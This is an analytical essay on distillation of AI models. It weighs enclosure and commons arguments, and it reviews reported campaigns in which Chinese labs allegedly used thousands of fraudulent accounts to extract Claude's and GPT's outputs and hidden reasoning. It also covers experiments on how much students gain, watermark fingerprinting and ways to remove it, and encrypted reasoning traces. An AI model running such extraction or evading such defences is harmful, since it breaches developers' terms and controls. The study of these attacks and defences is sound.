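From about the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, English landowners fenced off fields and pastures that villagers had farmed and grazed together. Historians call this enclosure, and they still argue about whether it raised harvests enough to justify what the villagers lost. In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), the law professor James Boyle applied the term to information, describing a second enclosure in which patents and copyright spread to things that nobody had owned before, such as human genes and business methods.

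Yochai Benkler, another law professor, had made a similar argument in *Free as the Air to Common Use* (1999). He defined the public domain as the set of uses anyone may make of information without asking. A company can therefore enclose information it doesn't own if the law lets it forbid a use that was previously free. The changes that worried him included a proposal to make mass-market licences easier to enforce. An anti-distillation clause fits this account of enclosure well, since the user owns the answer but may not do something with it that an owner normally could. Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) describes how volunteers produce encyclopedias and software together without a boss or a wage. Developers now train their models on that kind of work.

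Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, applies the idea to AI from a Marxian standpoint. Lawyers and engineers used to have some power over their employers because their expertise was inseparable from them. AI companies can now store a version of that expertise on their own servers and rent it out by the token. "The inputs are collective; the infrastructure is private," Timcke writes. Token prices are low for now, but railways and telephone networks were also cheap before customers depended on them.

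The Indian NGO IT for Change focuses more on the terms on which people shared their work. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse an article if they credit it and release adaptations on the same terms (known as share-alike). IT for Change's *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons* (2026) cites Ramya Chandrasekhar, a researcher at the French science agency CNRS, who notes that nobody can trace or enforce such conditions once the text has gone into a model's weights. This is awkward for developers who base their own case on consent. Anthropic expects customers to honour the condition on which it sells answers, but Wikipedia's volunteers also attached a condition to the articles they gave away. Developers answer that a copyright licence matters only to someone who needs permission, and that they don't need permission to train. Courts are still deciding whether that is legally right, but it is a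 rather weak answer to the moral objection.

Other writers think the enclosure comes from secrecy. Katyal, Morten and Dean argue in *The Third Enclosure Movement* that trade secrecy has become the leading form of legal protection for generative AI, covering source code, model designs and training data. A company doesn't have to register a trade secret, and has to prove it has one only if it sues. Rohini Lakshané, a technologist writing in the magazine Bot Populi, adds that this secrecy stops outside researchers from checking the training data for bias or building alternatives. Katyal and colleagues also describe a second stage of enclosure, in which websites, often run by the people who made the commons, block crawlers because they don't want AI companies to take their material without paying.

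The private sale of public knowledge predates AI. Academic publishers have long taken researchers' work for free and sold it back to their universities, a parallel that Hedoin draws at length in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era*. Schneier (2026), in *As the AI Arms Race Ramps up*, recalls Aaron Swartz, the activist whom the US government charged with a felony for downloading thousands of articles from the JSTOR archive. Taxpayers had paid for much of the research they couldn't read. The comparison favors AI developers in one respect, because a publisher that holds the copyright in an article can stop everyone else from selling it, whereas a developer controls only one of several products that companies have made from roughly the same text.

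### How much the origin of knowledge proves

The argument from origin concerns a model's epistemic value, which is the value it has because it supplies knowledge and sound reasoning. Commercial value is broader, since customers also pay for speed and email integration, and public text contributes very little to either. When a nurse asks Claude whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, the answer has epistemic value if it is correct and its reasoning would also work for other pairs of drugs. That value comes from both public text and the developer's later training.

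The public has contributed a great deal to AI models, but that alone doesn't make their developers enclosers. The value of a cardiologist's expertise also comes largely from knowledge that other people made, and nobody accuses cardiologists of enclosing medicine when they charge for their work. The same is true of almost every expert and useful product. The developers differ because they try to control what customers do with the knowledge afterwards. A cardiologist who made patients promise never to study medicine would look much more like an encloser, because that restriction resembles the one Anthropic places on its customers.

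It is also harder to say what the public has lost. Villagers could no longer graze their cows on a pasture once it was fenced off, whereas developers can point out that Wikipedia is still available after they train a model on it. Boyle recognized this difference. Too many cows can ruin a pasture, but reading a poem doesn't use it up, so the usual worry about information is whether people will keep producing it.

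Developers can also argue that they earned their control through work. The classic source is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people hold the earth in common, but that the labour of gathering acorns under an oak makes them the gatherer's property, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". The developers did work, but so did the encyclopedia editors and the people who answered strangers' questions on forums, and their labour went into the same product. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that adding labour to something is enough to make all of it yours. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice.

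It seems fair that a developer should own its weights, which would not exist without it. The ban on distillation goes further, as if Locke's gatherer sold acorns on condition that no buyer ever plant one. The gatherer may be free to ask for that promise, but then the buyer's agreement justifies the restriction far more than the labour of gathering does.

Locke's remaining condition is that enough be left for others. Nozick took this to mean that nobody should end up worse off than if the thing had stayed in common. His example supports the developers. A researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that remain plentiful, and sells it only on strict terms, deprives nobody, because without the researcher there would be no drug. In the same way, without Anthropic there would be no Claude. A critic therefore needs evidence that training and selling these models leaves people worse off in some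 other way.

### The state of the commons

The evidence is clearest for Wikipedia and for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. Vincent and Pham collect several of the figures in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen 8% from the year before. On Stack Overflow, people asked about 78% fewer questions in late 2025 than a year earlier.

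Wikipedia's figure is the less alarming of the two. The foundation had just improved its method of screening out bots, and it blamed social media as well as AI. Page views also measure readers, not editors. But some readers later become editors or donors, which is why researchers worried in 2015, when Google began to answer searches with text from Wikipedia without crediting it. They described a "paradox of reuse," in which the more useful other companies make Wikipedia's content, the fewer people visit the site and keep it going. Google could fix most of that by adding links. Many chatbots now search the web and link to sources too, though a reader who already has the answer has little reason to click.

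Meanwhile, Wikipedia's costs have risen. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated programs were collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which the foundation stores on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres.

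Stack Overflow has declined more sharply, though its traffic had been falling for years before ChatGPT appeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI in a 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other forums. The drop was similar among experienced and new users, and users' ratings of post quality didn't change. This suggests the site lost good questions as well as repetitive ones.

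It is less clear whether the public is worse off overall, because the programmers who left were presumably getting help elsewhere. Vincent and Pham call the situation a "quasi-enclosure", a term they borrow from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Solutions that programmers posted on Stack Overflow went into a public archive that anyone could download. If a programmer solves a bug with Claude Code instead, the record may go to Anthropic, which can use it to improve its next model unless the programmer has opted out. Other programmers still benefit, but only by using the model.

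Vincent and Pham sort the possibilities by how much effort people put into making knowledge and how much of the result ends up in public hands. They think effort is currently high, and perhaps rising, because AI tools help people build things they couldn't have built before, while the public share is low. For now the public gets much of the value back because companies sell access cheaply or give it away, but they could stop. In one of Vincent and Pham's examples, a developer drops its $200-a-month plan and sells only $100,000-a-month packages to employers who want to replace their staff. By then, the archive that people used to rely on would be years out of date.

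Websites are also closing to crawlers, which bears most directly on distillation. A site can restrict crawlers through its terms of use, a paywall or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues counted these restrictions in C4, a widely used training corpus made from Common Crawl. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of C4's text and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of use restricted 45% of the corpus. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

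These barriers mainly restrict university researchers, small developers and non-profit archives that follow the rules and can't afford licences. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, and rich companies can pay for a licence. This weakens the developers' suggestion that rivals can get public knowledge from the original sources. OpenAI collected much of its text when most sites were open, which a start-up founded in 2026 can't do. For the start-up, a large model's outputs may be one of the few remaining ways to reach some of that knowledge.

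By Locke's standard, the developers' position has weakened. They probably left enough and as good for others when they first copied the web, but the copying and the products they made from it have since helped to shrink what is left. The companies they accuse of distillation contributed by crawling the web too, and the sites themselves chose to restrict access.

Even if the developers owe the public something for this, they don't necessarily owe it to DeepSeek or xAI. Allowing distillation would not bring questions back to Stack Overflow or pay for Wikipedia's servers. It also would not help with the narrowing of culture that IT for Change describes, in which models reproduce dominant languages and styles and treat Indonesian batik motifs, for instance, as patterns without meaning. A student model trained on Claude's answers would probably inherit Claude's gaps. The public origin of the training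 data supports a distiller's case only when the distiller gives something back, most obviously by releasing its weights. A company that distils Claude into another closed model is also using public knowledge to build a private product.

The complaint that developers are hypocrites embarrasses companies such as Anthropic, but it does not clear distillers. In a January 2025 essay for the newsletter Data Leverage, Vincent pointed out that the companies claim a right to train on anything they can get while denying rivals the right to train on outputs. If OpenAI sued a sympathetic distiller, he wrote, it would look like one lone driver in the carpool lane trying to arrest another. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, jokes about a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the same pier. If both the developer and the distiller are breaking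 the rules, the people with a grievance are the writers whose work was used for training.

### Learning from a rival's product

The argument from competition starts from the principle that everyone is free to use ideas and facts once somebody has made them public, whoever discovered them and whatever it cost, so it doesn't depend on any debt. Benkler took the title of his 1999 article from a statement of this principle by Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court, in a 1918 dissent. The majority in that case stopped one news agency from copying news that another had paid to gather, so the developers' complaint about free-riding has a respectable history too.

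Companies often learn from their rivals' products. A carmaker can buy a competitor's car and take it apart to find out why the doors close quietly. The competitor can't object, even if it spent years on the doors. Customers can then get quiet doors from two companies instead of one. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* similarly compares distillation to reverse engineering.

Sokhansanj adds that the developers have gained from this freedom too, since they relied on open-source software and published research, and they improve their models with data from users. Smaller rivals lack comparable computing power and user data, and distillation partly makes up for this. If the state gave the leading companies broad rights to stop distillation, their lead would become harder to challenge, even where it came mostly from being early or rich rather than better.

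Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation has become common. He works on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, and says its researchers distilled them from a mixture of open and closed models. NVIDIA's Nemotron models were distilled in large part from Chinese open-weight ones. The link between two models can also be too indirect for any simple rule. A team might use a GPT model to create examples for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, run that program over millions of documents, and train a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. GPT's influence on it could be real but very slight, and a strict reading of OpenAI's terms might still cover it, depending on what the new model competes with.

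Lambert fears that a crackdown aimed at China would mostly hurt American academics and small companies, who build on Chinese open-weight models. He thinks replacing those models would take six months or more. He also repeats the investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may even benefit the leading companies, because laboratories that depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. This is speculation, but it challenges the assumption that every copied answer harms the developer.

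On 30 April 2026, in the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. He first told OpenAI's lawyer that "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies," and said "Partly" only when pressed. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) suggests that Musk may feel entitled to do so, since he helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit and alleges that its leaders stole it from him. His answer about xAI is good evidence, because he gave it in court and it could expose his company to a claim. His claim about other companies is weaker evidence, because it makes xAI's conduct look normal, and a common practice can still be a breach of contract. He also didn't say how much distillation xAI had done or whether it mattered.

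The comparison with carmakers also has limits. The carmaker still has to design its own doors, find suppliers and retool a factory, which gives the competitor time to earn its money back. Distillation can cut out some of the equivalent work, and a shorter delay strengthens the developers' argument about investment. The length of the delay depends on how much capability passes from teacher to student.

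A more basic limit is that the freedom to learn from a product doesn't include a right to buy it. A company can normally choose its customers, so a carmaker could usually refuse to sell to its rivals' engineers. The argument from competition is therefore stronger against new property rights in outputs and government penalties for distillation as such than against a developer that closes an account. Its leading defenders accept this. Sokhansanj wants developers to detect distillers and cut them off, and wants prosecutors to pursue those who get back in with false identities. Lambert says that no one should be able to extract what a developer never meant to reveal, such as hidden reasoning traces. They disagree with the developers less than the language of theft and enclosure suggests, and mostly about how to treat honest, paying customers.

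### Proposed remedies

Reciprocity is the remedy that would change most for distillers. A developer that trains freely on other people's work would have to let others train on its outputs. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, proposed a version in July 2026 that Gruber (2026) and Willison (2026) both quote. Congress would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for US companies. Thompson thinks that stopping distillation is nearly impossible anyway and that the leading laboratories would be fine. Their knowledge would then contribute to further innovation, and American open-weight models could compete better with Chinese ones.

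The law's main weakness is that it would settle authors' dispute with the developers in the developers' favour, and the compensation would go to other AI companies. Thompson is betting that the public would benefit indirectly from cheaper and more open models. That may well be true for people who use AI a lot, but it does little for a novelist whose sales have suffered. Developers could also get round a requirement to sell answers to distillers by raising API prices, hiding more of the reasoning, or replacing raw access with finished products, in which bulk collection is much harder. Vincent and Pham want more research on distillation too, but they would pair it with rules that give both writers and AI companies some control over how others use their work. Their approach would be better for writers and would leave room for some version of the ban.

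Share-alike duties would help the public more directly. Under a strict version, a developer that trained on Wikipedia would have to release the resulting model on similarly open terms. It is hard to decide how much share-alike text should trigger the duty. Wikipedia made up about 3% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. It seems harsh to make a company open a whole model because of 3% of its text, but it also seems odd that the most reliable part of the mix should count for so little. A developer could avoid the duty by leaving Wikipedia out, which would make its model a bit worse without benefiting the commons. Outsiders could not easily check whether a developer had used Wikipedia, which is one reason Katyal and colleagues want developers to document where their data came from. They also suggest a fair-use exception to trade secrecy, which would let outsiders use some secret information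 for purposes such as research.

A third proposal is for governments to build models that the public owns. Lakshané's example is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. BLOOM showed that a public project can train a large model and give it away, but Timcke, a critic of the AI companies, says that only a small number of firms can afford to train frontier models. A public model that lagged far behind would be useful for research and for neglected languages, but it wouldn't push down the price of Claude. Distillation would make catching up cheaper, as it did for Olmo, so a government that wants good public models has a reason to care about the ban. The government would also have to pay to run the model every day. People who propose public AI sometimes forget this cost, but Vincent and Pham include it under the name of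 public inference infrastructure.

The last idea is to leave the models in private hands and make their owners pay. An essay in Bot Populi draws on Thomas Paine, who argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that landowners owed a ground rent to everyone whom private property had shut out of the common land. Paine wanted a tax on inheritances to pay every person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. IT for Change similarly suggests levies to support the institutions that sustain shared knowledge. Even a one per cent levy on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have raised about $131 million, more than half of what the Wikimedia Foundation spends in a year. Wikimedia already runs a voluntary version called Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells technology companies structured access to its content.

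Wikipedia would be easy to pay because it has a bank account and a known list of projects. It would be harder to divide the rest of the money among millions of forum users, bloggers and scientists whose contributions nobody can measure. Paine avoided this problem by proposing to pay everyone the same amount, which is simple but makes the payment a general benefit instead of a debt owed to authors. Vincent and Pham also mention a conflict between paid and unpaid motives, and people who answer questions for pleasure might stop once money is involved. A tax on AI companies would also be easier to avoid than Paine's tax on land, because companies can move to a country with a lower tax.

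## How much distillation transfers, and what the accusations show

The developers' case for their bans and the critics' case against them both depend partly on how much a model improves by learning from another company's outputs. The accusations since 2025 include counts of accounts and requests but no measure of this improvement. Experiments on other models give a rough idea of how much those requests could have helped.

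### The accusations

DeepSeek came under suspicion first. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. After R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Interconnects reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of accessing the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI's memo to Congress of 12 February 2026 also covered other Chinese companies and university laboratories.

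Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request plus the answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. To link accounts to companies, it used IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic also matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to the company's public product plans, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Honest customers also switch quickly, so the match with the product plans is stronger evidence than the switch. Outsiders can't check either, because Anthropic holds the logs.

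The reported numbers then grew quickly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June 2026 that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May through July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Anthropic also added Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the four laboratories it had already accused, bringing the total to seven. It attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

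Two days earlier, on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had alleged in their joint advisory that six companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness", had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. All of the companies except StepFun are also on Anthropic's list.

OpenAI then published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. OpenAI says that the operators had been trying since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. These disclosures make part of what Sokhansanj wrote in July out of date. He saw no evidence then that distillers were obtaining full non-public reasoning chains, but Anthropic now reports that both Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's actual traces.

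China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation. In its place, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. Tian accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry distils. That is an argument that the conduct is normal, and it leaves open whether Alibaba did what Anthropic alleges. (Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later.)

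DeepSeek did answer the earlier charge about its V3 and R1 models in material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025. The company said its web crawl contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but it denied adding such text on purpose.

### From exchanges to training data

An exchange with Claude doesn't always produce a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal software, which breaks Anthropic's terms but isn't distillation. Some of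 the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which probably makes the exchanges harder to sort. This suggests that the counts overstate the training data. They also leave out transcripts that laboratories bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

Suppose, though, that a student model learned from every exchange and that each contained 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. The 16 million exchanges alleged in February would then total 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training V3, the model it used to build R1. The table applies the same assumptions to each of Anthropic's counts.

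| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of 14.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | before February 2026 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | before February 2026 | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | before February 2026 | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 58 billion | 0.4% |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 302 billion | 2% |
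| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 46 billion | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 24 billion | 0.2% |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 0.8 billion | 0.005% |

V3 is only a point of comparison, since each laboratory trains its models on a different amount of text. The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may also be too low, because a long programming session can be many times that length. At 20,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would equal about 20% of V3's training total. But much of a long session is files the customer sent, and a distiller mainly wants the part Claude wrote.

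At the 2025 list price of Claude's mid-sized Sonnet models, $15 per million output tokens, the 32 billion tokens would have cost about $480,000. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at the same price, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would have cost $4,500, and even a hundred times as many would add less than half a million dollars.

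A fraction of a per cent can still matter a lot, depending on where in training it is used. The first stage of training needs trillions of tokens. A finetuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, but it has a large effect on how the model uses what it already knows. Lambert thinks distillation helps most at this stage. He is much less impressed by the use of Claude as a grader during reinforcement learning, which Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. He thinks DeepSeek used so few samples that it was probably starting off an internal model or running a small experiment.

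### Is distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI make a much stronger claim than Anthropic. They say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference looks weak by volume, because "billions of tokens" is tiny next to the trillions in a modern training run. The agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of those models didn't exist yet when V3 and R1 came out.

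| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", neither of which is the name of an OpenAI product. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, but the closest match for the second came out in April 2025. So DeepSeek could have used at most three of the twelve for the original R1.

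A more charitable reading is that the agencies lumped together several versions of DeepSeek's models, which included updates to V3 in March and August 2025 and to R1 in May. Claude 3.7 could then have helped with the May version of R1. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late to count as mid-2025, and the version of R1 that alarmed Washington was the one from January.

The list for Moonshot is odd in other ways. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download it and train on its outputs, which the agencies elsewhere call legitimate distillation. The list names one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that Moonshot would have gained little from distilling in 2025.

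The agencies further allege that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a claim that the White House has also made, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving Fable, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus. The two accounts don't fit together well, though the agencies may have seen something that Anthropic didn't, for instance from cloud companies that resell Claude. The allegation matters a great deal because Kimi K3 is one of the strongest open-weight models.

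None of these errors shows that the companies didn't distil. Anthropic has fairly specific evidence against Alibaba, which turned up to nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day into finetuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Zhipu had Claude write training tasks, solve them, grade answers and filter data, so it may well have come to depend on Claude. The claim about the "core" is therefore most plausible for Alibaba and Zhipu in 2026, and least plausible for DeepSeek in 2024, when it built the models that started the controversy.

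Sokhansanj used DeepSeek to argue the opposite. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in the February count and yet was among China's best developers, so distillation couldn't have been the main reason for its success. Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million exchanges in a fortnight weakens this argument for DeepSeek's newer models but not for V3 and R1, though part of that total was customer traffic that DeepSeek passed on.

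### What students gain in experiments

Experiments, unlike the accusations, can compare the same student model trained with and without a teacher's outputs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the belief, common in early 2023, that a small open model could nearly match ChatGPT after some training on its answers. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge, and more imitation data could make them worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but little of its knowledge. The researchers concluded that open developers would do better to improve their base models.

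That study used finished answers and, by today's standards, very weak students. Reasoning traces turned out to work much better. For the R1 paper, DeepSeek finetuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had written. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, solved 47.0%.

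Muennighoff and colleagues needed far fewer examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They finetuned another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which still showed its traces at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because of a technique that makes it keep reasoning for longer.

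A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen must have known most of it already. The traces seem to have taught it to work through a problem at length and check its own steps. That would reconcile s1 with the 2023 study, since finetuning on a teacher's outputs adds few facts but can add a method if the student has the background to use it. So DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered. They were 150 times as many examples as s1 used, and nearly a fifth as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. But a student that already reasons well has less to gain from a teacher than Qwen did.

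In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), students that learned from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Students that saw only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems. This is good evidence that the full reasoning is worth hiding. Students could still solve most of the problems without seeing it, although some of that score must come from what they could do beforehand.

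OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, reports a similar comparison on programming and defensive security work. OpenAI finetuned copies of one base model, some on a teacher's exact traces and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on exact traces did better on cybersecurity tests, including after a light round of reinforcement learning. Both companies want governments to act against distillation, so neither is a neutral tester, but the results agree with the independent work from 2025.

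Customers still can't use the most efficient kind of distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's full probabilities. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that training small models this way took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Alibaba could do this because it owned the large model. Rivals who distil Claude also need plenty of hardware. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, says a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on how much computing power it has for training.

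Distillation seems to give a laboratory with a good base model a large and cheap improvement in reasoning and programming, especially if the laboratory is some way behind its competitors. It doesn't provide the base model. How much it helps a laboratory that has nearly caught up is much less certain, which is the case the developers worry about most.

### The effect on investment

Better evidence that distillation works doesn't yet show that it discourages investment. According to Uren, Anthropic told lawmakers in its June letter that the attacks turn "hundreds of billions of dollars in American investment and R&D" into a subsidy for geopolitical competitors. That figure describes what investors have put in, not what they have lost. To show a loss, a developer would need something like customers who left for a distilled rival, or prices it had to cut because of one.

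The clearest cost on record is the meaningful revenue that Anthropic says it gave up by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Its Opus 4.6 model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so each trillion would be worth $5 million to $25 million. Anthropic admits that this gives the industry a reason to do nothing, since distillers are also paying customers. Uren adds that users in China often pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, because resellers exploit free trial credits and sell the logs of their customers' conversations. Anthropic would lose money to fraud even if nobody trained on the logs.

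### Proving that a model learned from another

Logs can show that a laboratory sent Claude three million requests, but not that it trained on the answers. Some Chinese models say they are Claude when asked, which is often taken as a sign of such training. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs, since a model that learns to predict their next token will also learn to give Claude's name. But the web contains many of Claude's answers, so a model might also pick up the habit from ordinary crawling. DeepSeek says V3 took in OpenAI's text this way.

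A developer can get better evidence of distillation by watermarking its model's text in advance. One common method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step, and makes the model slightly favour green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. A student model that trains on enough of this text picks up a weaker version of the same preference.

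Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe how to test for it. The developer gives the suspect model $n$ pieces of text and records how much probability, on average, the model gives to green tokens as the next token. Call this average $g$, and let $\gamma$ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A model that never learned from the teacher should have a $g$ close to $\gamma$. The probability that it would score as high as $g$ by luck is at most

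$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right)$$

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the suspect model gives green tokens a total probability of 27% instead of 25%. With 1,000 pieces of text, $p$ is 0.45, which is not statistically significant. With 10,000, it falls to 0.0003. The developer can also test a closed model by sampling one token after each text and counting how many are green.

Favouring green tokens makes the teacher's answers a bit worse, because the best token is sometimes red. Xu and colleagues reduce this loss of quality by using a third model to estimate what a student is likely to learn. They favour green tokens most strongly when this model gives them a high probability, and barely favour the improbable ones, since a student would rarely learn those. On a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01, with the teacher equally accurate under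 both methods. The method also worked when the developer didn't know the student's design.

A $p$ of 0.01 is decent evidence about one suspect, but a developer who tested a hundred innocent models at that threshold would expect to accuse one of them. Adding fingerprints now would also not help with R1, or with any other model that learned from unmarked text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a determined distiller can remove fingerprints without making the student worse. A fingerprint also identifies the teacher but not how the student's developer obtained the text. If a laboratory collected the text from public web pages, its model might carry the mark even though the laboratory never opened an account or accepted any terms.

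### Hiding or altering the reasoning

Developers would rather prevent distillation than prove it afterwards, and they focus on protecting reasoning traces. Claude's API encrypts the reasoning it returns, and the customer sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now also rejects a request if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or earlier messages that came before a piece of reasoning. This check applies to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to API accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

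The check causes problems for some honest customers. A company that runs long sessions often shortens the older part of the conversation to save money, or adds a tool halfway through, and both count as changes. The company can switch to new features that Anthropic built for these cases. If it instead lets the API drop the affected reasoning, Claude answers without that reasoning and may use many more tokens.

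Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to EconoTimes, they block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. A customer who sends a million requests a day could still have up to a thousand harmless ones blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

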